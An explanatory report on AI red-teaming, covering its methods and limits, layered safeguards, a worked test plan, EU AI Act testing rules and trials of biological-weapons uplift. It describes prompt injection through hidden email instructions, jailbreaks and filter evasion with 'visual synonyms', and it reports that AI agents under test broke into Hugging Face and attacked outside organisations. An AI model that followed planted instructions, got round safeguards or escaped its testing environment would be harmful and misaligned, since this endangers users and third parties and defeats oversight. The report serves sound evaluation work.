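# When to red-team an AI system: checking known risks, testing safeguards, and the limits on finding unknown harms

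## What red-teaming is, and what counts as a known or unknown risk

Red-teaming is an attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to learn about the system. A red team tries an input, looks at the output, adjusts the input and tries again. It then reports to whoever commissioned the work, usually the developer and sometimes a government. The team may consist of company staff, outside experts, members of the public at an open event, or another AI model that writes attacks.

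Official definitions are broader than this and differ slightly. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". *AI Red Teaming* (2023), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, extended the term to flaws in data, infrastructure and applications. People also use the word for capability tests, which measure what a model can do at its best, usually with its refusals reduced or removed. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which came out of a workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, singles out that confusion. The distinction matters most in work on weapons, where "can the model do this?" and "can an attacker make the released product do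 this?" may have different answers.

The name comes from war games. Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century played *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with teams that tested the protection of classified systems, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), who tell this history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think the practice became narrower along the way. A military red team could question the assumptions of a whole plan before anyone carried it out, whereas most AI red teams look for flaws in a model that already exists.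 This matters for unknown risks because a team assigned only to get past a model's refusals isn't free to say, as a military red team could, that the planners are worried about the wrong threat.

### One system and four kinds of test

Suppose an assistant built on a chat model reads and summarises its user's email, and can draft and send replies. Its developer worries that a scammer might have it write fraudulent letters, or trick it into sending him somebody else's bank details.

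In a fixed evaluation, the developer tests every model on the same items. For example, it might write 500 emails that contain hidden instructions, run them all on each new version, and count how often the assistant follows the instructions. The counts are comparable because only the model changes between runs. But the emails don't change when the assistant resists them, whereas a red-teamer whose first email fails writes another based on how the first one failed.

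*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about attack success rates (the share of attacks that a human or program judges successful), notes that automated methods blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A program that only replays past successful attacks is running a fixed evaluation rather than red-teaming. Developers also deliberately turn red-team findings into fixed evaluations. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers, had the language model GPT-4 produce more like them, and used the larger set as a repeatable check, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

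In a penetration test, a computer security exercise, hired testers would try to break into the servers that hold the mail or steal a login. They could succeed without the model producing any text, and they know they have succeeded when they gain access that the owner did not grant. An AI red team often has to argue about what counts as a failure, such as whether a pushy but truthful letter asking for money is one. Somebody has to decide this before the results can be interpreted. A large red-teaming exercise, in the Frontier Model Forum's broad sense, could well include a penetration test.

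A controlled trial measures what difference the assistant makes to people. The developer would recruit volunteers, randomly give half of them the assistant and the rest a search engine, ask everyone to write a fraudulent letter for a test audience that had agreed to take part, and compare how many readers each half deceived. The difference is called uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Red-teaming seldom measures uplift. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. An alarming transcript from the email assistant may therefore contain only what a scammer could have copied from a website.

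### The layers of a chat model's defences

Red teams seldom attack a bare model. Developers surround the model with safeguards, meaning anything that stops misuse. If a user asks the email assistant for a letter that will cheat pensioners out of their savings, for example, different safeguards act at different moments.

An input filter, a separate program that is often a smaller AI model, can block the request before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model may decline it because of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests its developer classes as harmful. If the model writes the letter anyway, an output filter can withhold it from the user. Software and staff also monitor many conversations for patterns, such as an account that asks for the letter in six innocent-looking pieces over a week. Monitoring can lead to a warning or a ban.

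Developers arrange the layers in different ways. In DALL-E 3, a language model received each request before the image generator did, and either refused it or rewrote it to fit the policy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' published safety policies, classifies training, filters and usage monitoring as deployment measures. It separates these from containment, the security that prevents theft of the model. The distinction is useful because a thief can run a stolen copy without the filters or monitoring. Of these safeguards, the copy keeps only the refusal training, which further training can undo.

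The result of a red-team exercise depends on which layers were present. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained or filtered to refuse, and one that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product because an output filter catches the answer. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off by stage of development. Testing an early version without safeguards gives the developer a first idea of the model's capabilities but little idea of what the public will encounter. A later version with filters is closer to the released product, but may still lack policy enforcement and systems for detecting and responding to abuse. The released product has all of these layers, but the public is already using it. Readers of a red-team report should check early on which version was tested, because "the testers got the model to write the letter" is a different finding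 at each stage.

### Three things people call "unknown"

A known risk is a kind of harm that somebody described before the test, clearly enough for testers to say what would count as finding it. These descriptions are usually kept in a list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, reports that red-teamers use taxonomies of harm to organise their attacks. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of practitioners, found that red-teaming typically starts with a hypothesis about the risks. People use "unknown" to mean at least three different things in relation to such a list.

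The mildest kind of unknown risk is a new instance of a known harm. Suppose a user asks the email assistant for a letter in Welsh in which a locksmith demands a deposit for work he will never do, and the assistant writes it. The letter is new, but fraud was already on the list of known harms, and the user only had to ask. Searching for more instances is routine work for a red team, and a program can do much of it.

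Testers may know about a harm but miss a new route to it. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. The scammer never talks to the assistant directly, and the user has done nothing wrong. Testers who had only considered dishonest users would have missed this attack, even with theft and fraud on their list of harms. Microsoft's scheme for recording findings separates the attacker's technique, the weakness it exploits and the resulting impact, so testers can record a new technique that leads to an expected impact.

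Red teams face some pressure to look for new routes of attack. Practitioners in *Organization Matters* reported that defenders who know the attack taxonomy in advance often strengthen the system against the attacks it covers, which then achieve less.

Unknown harms are hard to illustrate because describing one makes it known, so this example is invented. People let an AI assistant answer messages from their relatives for a year, and many of them later fall out with their families over promises they don't remember making. The harm doesn't fall under fraud, privacy or any other risk on existing lists. Every reply was polite and accurate, so a tester who read any one of them would have passed it. Once a researcher describes the pattern, it becomes a known risk, and the next red team can test for it with a long series of family messages.

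Whether a harm counts as new or as a known harm reached by a new route depends on how broadly the list of known risks is worded. If the list includes "damage to the user's relationships", the family quarrels are a new route to a harm already on it. If it includes "harm to people", no harm would ever be unknown. But testers couldn't tell from such a broad entry what to try or what would count as a failure, which is why the definition of a known risk requires a description that testers can use.

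### The 2023 workshop and OpenAI's account

One source for the view that red-teaming suits known risks better than unknown ones is an online workshop held on 12 September 2023. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, organised it to inform the UK government before the AI Safety Summit that November. The participants came from universities and public research bodies, NGOs, including charities, companies, the legal profession and government. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) summarised the discussion in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*. They described red-teaming as useful for medium-term risks and for assessing known ones, and listed "identifying unknown or chronic risks" among the method's key limitations. The participants also thought that governments should not build mandatory risk management around red-teaming or any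 other single method.

A chronic risk builds up slowly, but it can still be a known risk. People have worried for years that those who hand over their writing will write worse. A developer could put that on its list of risks, but a short exercise with the email assistant would not detect it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

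The workshop is limited evidence because it was a discussion, and its report summarises the participants' views. It did not include an experiment to measure how many undisclosed harms red teams miss. *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, a blog post by CLTR, one of the workshop's organisers, reports that many people at the summit observed that red-teaming and model evaluations work best "when you know precisely what you are looking for" and will not catch "unknown unknowns". This is weak as a second confirmation because the two accounts come from overlapping groups of people. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, co-wrote the workshop report and attended the summit for CLTR.

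OpenAI's paper of November 2024 seems to contradict this. Ahmad and colleagues list four things that external red-teaming achieves, starting with the discovery of novel risks. The others are stress-testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge and providing an independent assessment. Their example is GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation. Red-teamers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI then built safeguards and an evaluation to detect departures from the preset voices.

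Most of the contradiction goes away if "unknown" can mean either a new route to a familiar harm or a new kind of harm. Ahmad and colleagues link the voice imitation to fraud and impersonation, which people had described long before. The developer was surprised by a new route to those harms, since the model copied a voice with no impostor present. Other findings in the paper also concern familiar harms. Red-teamers found a new way past the defences OpenAI had built into DALL-E against sexually explicit images, using "visual synonyms", or stand-ins for the forbidden content. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. The paper's definition of novel risks covers those that come with new capabilities, new modalities (such as speech) or changed behaviour, so a new route to a familiar harm can count. The workshop's doubt is most plausible for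 new kinds of harm, although its published takeaways do not define "unknown".

The three senses leave some cases unclear. The GPT-4o finding would have had no obvious place on a list that said only "a person uses the model to impersonate someone", and the red-teamers deserve credit for reporting it. OpenAI also gives some teams open-ended instructions, and when a finding falls under no existing policy, its staff have to decide whether to write a new one. This process could pick up a new kind of harm if a tester noticed it. The workshop participants may have had more narrowly defined exercises in mind. The instructions that Feffer and colleagues collected range from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories, and they conclude that instructions implicitly limit the harms an exercise can reveal.

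Neither the workshop nor OpenAI's paper measured whether open-ended red-teaming finds new kinds of harm often enough to rely on. The paper is a developer's account of its own practice, and it reports successes without counting what the same teams missed. Developers had also promised little on this point by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues searched the twelve safety policies, including OpenAI's, for a commitment to a process for identifying new domains of risk, and no company scored above 10 per cent. The companies' testers may do more than the companies have promised.

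## Deciding whether a red team fits the question

Someone who is worried about an AI system and has money to test it can ask five questions before hiring a red team. The order matters because an early "no" usually means the money would be better spent on a different method.

### Five questions to ask in order

The first question is whether anyone can name the harm the red team would look for. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues list well-defined flaws first among the conditions for useful red-teaming. The method of attack can be unexpected, as long as everyone agrees afterwards that the team found a flaw. The brief draws on a public exercise in August 2023 at DEF CON, a computer security conference, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute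 slots. The organisers had fixed 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, so the event could not reveal a harm that nobody had listed. A developer who can say only that the system "might do something bad" should begin with records of real use and incident reports.

A red team also fits better when a judge could recognise the harm in a transcript, or in the record of a run if the system takes actions. The credit card challenge was easy to judge because the organisers had planted the number. It drew more than 2,000 submissions, and in over a thousand of them a model revealed the number. Friedler and colleagues give fairness as an example of a poor fit, because a report of an unfair answer will start an argument about what fairness is. Research often targets disputed harms. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed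 104 papers, of which 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that people agree on, such as leaks of private data.

Defining a disputed harm more narrowly can make it testable. One DEF CON challenge was to make a model call some group of people less "valuable", and the organisers spelled out that this could mean general importance, moral worth or deserving human rights. But a narrower definition doesn't help when no single transcript contains the harm. Suppose a bank's model rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men. Each rejection letter gives a plausible reason, so only a comparison of thousands of decisions would reveal the difference.

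The harm also has to appear within the length of the test. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers mentioned six or seven months of testing before release. Even six months of expert testing would not show how six months of nightly conversations affect a lonely user, because the testers would only be pretending to have confided in the assistant for that long.

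The choice also depends on whether anyone will try to defeat the system. A developer worried about scammers needs testers who adapt as a scammer would. If the concern is instead that a pharmacist will misread the assistant's summary of a prescription, the developer would learn more from a sample of ordinary use, which gives an estimate of how often the mistake happens. A red team can't provide that estimate because it looks for failures wherever it can find them. CSET suggests supplementing red-teaming with controlled releases to small groups, similar to software beta tests, to learn how people actually behave.

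Finally, someone should be able to name a decision that the result could change. Every exercise in Feffer and colleagues' comparison found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The decision can be smaller, such as adding a filter, limiting a feature to vetted customers or postponing a launch by a month. If the product will launch unchanged and on schedule whatever the testers find, the developer should decide who can act on the findings before paying for the test.

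### Six worries put through the questions

The answers below assume a developer that is testing its own model before release.

| Worry | Can anyone name it? | Can a judge see it in one transcript or run? | Does it fit in a test? | Adaptive adversary? | Decision at stake | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | Yes | In part: an expert can spot a dangerous answer | Answers do; laboratory work may not | Yes | Whether to release, and with which filters | Expert red team for the answers, controlled trial for the uplift |
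| Cyberattack capability | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Who gets access | Capability test on an isolated network, by testers who adapt |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Yes | Yes, with written rules for the judge | Yes | Yes | Whether to train further or add filters | Red team |
| Biased decisions across a population | Yes, once someone defines fairness | No | Yes | Rarely | Whether the model may decide cases at all | Statistical audit of matched cases |
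| Dependence that grows over months | Yes | No | No | No | Changes to the design, limits on use | Study that follows users for months |
| Harm from many systems interacting | In part | Only if the run includes all the systems | Sometimes | Sometimes | What agents may do without approval | Simulation with many agents, then monitoring |

Assessing biological risk takes two methods, because an expert can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate and dangerous, but not whether it would help a novice get further in a laboratory. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a case study for the Frontier Model Forum that one alarming output can't cause harm by itself, and that a model would have to be precise and reliable across many tasks to add to the danger. Cyberattacks are easier to judge, since the model either gets into the test network or doesn't, but the result depends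 on which network is used. CSET points out that what an attacker gains from a model depends partly on his skill and the defences he faces, and a test of the model alone leaves out the defences.

A red team could probably get a hiring model to insult an applicant, and the developer should fix that. But to find out whether the model discriminates by sex, an auditor would submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rejection rates. To find out whether people become dependent on an AI assistant, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who use it less or not at all.

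Harm from interacting systems is the least settled case. For example, landlords in one city might use pricing agents from five companies, and the agents might push up rents by reacting to one another. Each agent could still pass its own red-team exercise. A simulation of all five might reveal the pattern, but only if someone had guessed which systems would interact, and monitoring after release would have to catch what the simulation missed. A red team is useful if the worry is that a criminal will plant a message that spreads from agent to agent, because the team then has an attacker to imitate.

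### What the early exercises lacked

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises from the first years of commercial chatbots, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the DEF CON event. Some had a specific goal, such as finding threats to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. These broad goals often didn't produce the broad search organisers hoped for. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

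Three of the six projects published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and one of those released all 38,961 of its attacks. Developers followed no common reporting format, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether a problem had gone away. Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". They didn't want developers to abandon it, because in every case it had exposed behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. They worked from public documents, so the companies may have done better in private.

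Friedler and colleagues' other conditions address the same weaknesses. Outside groups should have access to the system, and the developer should disclose what those groups find and commit resources to repairs. Red-teaming should also be one part of a broader assessment, and Friedler and colleagues reject its use as a seal of approval.

At CSET's workshop in December 2024, participants still saw no agreed best practice. CSET proposed running each test of safeguards on an unguarded version as well and comparing the results. It also suggested comparing the prompts that defeat different versions of a model by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. This would quantify one aspect of an attack but not the effort behind it, since a three-word change may have taken a week to find. CSET also advised testing whole products, including the outside services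 they exchange data with, and repeating the tests as the model and its safeguards change.

By late 2026, testing had become more formal and more hazardous. EU law now requires developers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial tests, and regulators ask them how they use outside experts. Standards for those experts are unfinished. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, was still inviting advice on how independent and qualified the experts should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

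Testing an agent that can act on the internet can itself cause damage, and anyone who commissions such a test now has to plan for that. A chatbot session in 2023 could produce only text. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a report in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

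### A worked test plan

Feffer and colleagues turned their findings into a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. They offered it as a starting point that still needed evaluation. The plan below applies roughly the same sequence to the email assistant described earlier, whose developer is worried about stolen bank details. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
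|---|---|
| Question | Can an outsider who can only send email obtain a user's bank details from the assistant? |
| Decision | Whether the assistant may send replies without the user's approval at launch |
| Threat model | A scammer with some programming skill, an ordinary customer account, one week and £1,000, who wants details he can use for theft |
| Model version | The release candidate with its exact instructions, filters and tools, frozen until the test ends |
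| Access | Unlimited test mailboxes, plus a log of which safeguard blocked each attempt |
| Refusals | Full safeguards in the main test; a second test with filters off and refusals reduced |
| Team | Two people who have attacked AI assistants before, a fraud investigator and a security engineer, none of whom built the product |
| Budget | Four people for four weeks, and £20,000 of computing |
| Success criterion | A fake account number from a test mailbox reaches the attacker's test address without the user's approval |
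| Stopping rule | Stop after four weeks, or once the result meets the threshold; stop at once if any message leaves the closed mail system |
| Threshold for action | The team repeats each successful email on 300 new mailboxes; if even one leaks, the assistant launches able to draft replies but not to send them |

In the email case, the fraud investigator starts work before the attackers do and can say which details a thief could use. If an account number is useless without a name, the test would need a different success criterion. Anthropic used a similar order for its biology tests in 2023. Specialists first defined the threats, the barriers that stop people from doing harm, and the tasks that would show whether a model could overcome those barriers. Experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months probing the model, and Anthropic used their findings to build repeatable tests.

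The testers have more time, money and information than the scammer. Feffer and colleagues ask whether a team's resources realistically match the adversary's, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that a test of misuse works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They show how much effort can matter with the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them with several. The testers' advantage also means that a success may depend on information the scammer would never have. The repeat on 300 mailboxes addresses this problem if the team uses only the access a scammer would have.

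Running the test with and without safeguards helps explain the result. If an attack works only on the unguarded version, the safeguards are stopping it. If it works equally often on both, they add little protection against that attack. If no attack works on either version, the model may be hard to trick or the testers may have lacked skill, and the developer should find out which before concluding that the filters work.

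A program can search outgoing mail for the fake number, but a person should also read the messages in case the number appears in a form the program misses. The threshold is strict because email is cheap to send to many people. A scammer who emails 100,000 users and succeeds with one in 300 would get the details of about 330 people.

It's important to agree on the threshold before the test, because people with a launch date to meet will find reasons to call a successful attack unrealistic. Feffer and colleagues note that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams often lack the power to block one. An executive who isn't responsible for the launch date could sign the threshold and have the authority to enforce it. The stopping rule needs similar protection, so that nobody ends the test early because the team found little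 in the first two weeks.

Afterwards the team should record, at a minimum, the resources it used, whether it met the success criterion, what the developer will change and what other tests the assistant has had. Feffer and colleagues ask for these details and also want reports to name significant risks that the team knowingly left out, which here would include a thief who already has the user's password. Emails that succeeded as attacks can go into a fixed evaluation for later versions, but the team should search again after a major change to the model or its tools.

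### Whether the law should require adversarial testing

The 2023 workshop advised governments against mandating any single method, but the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing for some models. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), though that threshold is under review, according to the European Commission.

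The two positions are closer than they look. The Act makes adversarial testing one part of model evaluation and separately requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development, sale and use. Providers can follow an approved code of practice or a European standard, and Article 55 requires those that do neither to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The workshop was concerned that companies would rely on red-teaming alone, and these obligations don't allow that. The remaining dispute is whether a law should single out red-teaming at all.

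Opponents can argue that naming a method in law turns it into a formality. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process" if developers reported that they had done it without saying what they found or fixed. Article 55 only partly addresses this concern. It requires providers to document their tests, but it also places information that the regulator obtains under confidentiality rules, so the public may learn little. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that evaluators will miss threats they never considered. A regulator would therefore be wrong to treat a clean report as proof of safety.

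The argument for a duty to test is that, without one, the company that profits from a release also decides whether to test, how hard, and what to tell anyone. CSET doubted that legal liability would be enough to fix this, because harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify and companies could still keep their testing private. The break-ins of 2026 strengthened calls for enforcement. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, including fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify evaluation results.

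This last demand affects both arguments. A legal duty to test is defensible if the regulator can tell a serious test from a token one. Otherwise, the opponents' prediction is likely to come true.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the voluntary code of practice by then, but Meta had not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

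In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data, but one set covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, told reporters in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, ECO reported. The testing clause in Article 55 doesn't itself specify who must do the testing.

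Virkkunen also said that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts some research, but Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

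## Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons

A developer that worries about biological weapons has to find out what people can do with its model that they couldn't do without it. It can have experts question the model, give the model an exam, ask volunteers to write plans, or have volunteers work in a laboratory. The tests later in this list generally cost more and require less guesswork. Test results already affect what companies release. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

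### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift compares two groups of people who attempt the same task, one with ordinary tools such as a search engine and the other with those tools and the model. It is either the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the share who succeed without the model and *p*₁ is the share who succeed with it. If 2 per cent succeed without the model and 6 per cent with it, uplift is 4 percentage points as a difference and 3 as a ratio.

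*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks. But a ratio alone can mislead. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three but only a one in 1,000 chance of completing the fourth. His overall chance of success is one in 8,000. If a model makes the first three steps certain but doesn't help with the fourth, his chance rises to one in 1,000. The ratio is 8, but his chance of success has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

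Someone deciding whether to release the model needs both figures and a guess at how many people would try. If 80 people tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.01 to 0.08, which is still a large risk if one attack could kill a million people. A trial can't measure whether the model would lead more people to try.

The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, because it divides by zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as infinite uplift and as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, the result may be due to chance. If one novice in twenty could succeed unaided, a control group of eight would contain no successes about two-thirds of the time. A single success in the group using the model would then count as infinite uplift.

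When a red-teamer gets a model to give a dangerous answer, the developer learns neither *p*₀ nor *p*₁. The same information may be in a textbook, or it may be useless to a reader who can't tell whether it is right and has never worked in a laboratory. To measure uplift, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or just copied its answers.

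### Questioning by experts

Expert probing is the closest of these tests to ordinary red-teaming. Anthropic described one such exercise in its April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, questioned the model about every stage of an attack. They scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The median score was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave the model a 3, the highest score it received.

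The baseline for this scale is each expert's estimate of what a textbook or a colleague would have provided. Experts also have trouble judging how a novice would interpret an answer, because they can't forget what they know. Several of Anthropic's experts found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least. One warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023, when models were much weaker. That baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, but not how much a new release would add, since an attacker in 2026 could use a rival model instead. If a developer measured each new model against the one before, it could report almost no uplift each time while the total kept growing. Two reports may therefore not be comparable if they used different baselines.

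Probing does show how a model fails, which a score can't. The experts complained that Mythos Preview tended to propose elaborate plans over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and developed a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. A novice may waste months on such advice, which an expert will ignore.

### Exams for the model, and for people using it

Testers can replace the experts' impressions with a reproducible score by giving the model a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology, some with images. On the version that Anthropic uses, experts average 0.221 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 and Mythos Preview 0.574. To assess the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic used a harder test, an unpublished biological design problem that 57 specialists had also attempted. On average, Mythos Preview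 did better than three quarters of them, though not as well as the best.

A low score on such an exam is reassuring if the testers put enough effort into elicitation, the use of prompts and tools to bring out what a model can do. A high score is much less informative, because the exam doesn't test whether anyone could use the answers. Most leading models now score high. Anthropic dropped several tests from the Mythos Preview card because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already reached the top of their range.

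In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave similar questions to people. Ten novices without a scientific background alternated between using several 2025 models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions. Across eight sets of questions, accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and over 17 per cent with the models.

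The paper's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5 per cent accuracy means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent. Uplift was therefore about 12 or 13 percentage points as a difference and about 3.5 as a ratio. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the models clearly helped with questions on a screen.

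Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models gave no advantage on one long task, where people scored 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this made the task a test of reading the literature instead of searching for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

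The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, one of the question sets, the models scored 0.605 and the assisted novices 0.422. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore understate what someone more skilled at using the model, or more willing to trust it, could achieve.

### Planning exercises with a control group

In a planning exercise, people write the plan or protocol that an attacker would need and graders score it, so nobody handles a pathogen. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024. RAND called its exercise a red-team study, although it had a control group, which most red-team exercises lack. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, with four to six teams per condition, and graders scored the plans for viability. According to the review of uplift trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, teams with a language model scored 0.94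 times as high as those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI recruited 100 people for research tasks related to creating a biological threat. It split them into four groups of 25: experts with a model, experts without one, students with a model and students without one. The researchers measured the accuracy, completeness and originality of the answers, how long people took and how hard they found the work. The ratio was 1.15, which was again not statistically significant. Neither study found clear uplift, but groups this small can easily miss a moderate benefit, so the results don't rule one out.

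Anthropic's trials in 2025 produced higher ratios.

| Trial | Task | Ratio of scores with and without the model |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Plan an attack | 0.94 (not significant) |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Research tasks | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Draft a plan to acquire a weapon | 2.1 (significant) |
| Anthropic, card for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Draft a plan to acquire a weapon | Opus 4: 2.5 (significant); Sonnet 4: 1.7; 3.7 Sonnet: 1.5 (neither significant) |
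| Anthropic, card for Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Reconstruct a virus, on paper | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; 3.7 Sonnet: 1.32 |

These figures, from the same review, suggest that newer models helped more, since they had higher ratios than older ones in every card that compares several models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.5 between two trials of the same kind of task that were meant to measure the same thing, so ratios from different cards can't be reliably compared. Zhang and colleagues note that the trials of acquisition plans still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models.

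The ratios in the table also compare scores rather than chances of success, and a higher-scoring protocol can still be unworkable, as Anthropic's protocol trial for Mythos Preview shows. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet.

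The model raised participants' scores but not their chance of success, because no participant produced a complete protocol and even the best protocol had two critical failures. A future model that removed those two failures could raise the success rate above zero while adding only a few points to the score. Anthropic adds that there would still be a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

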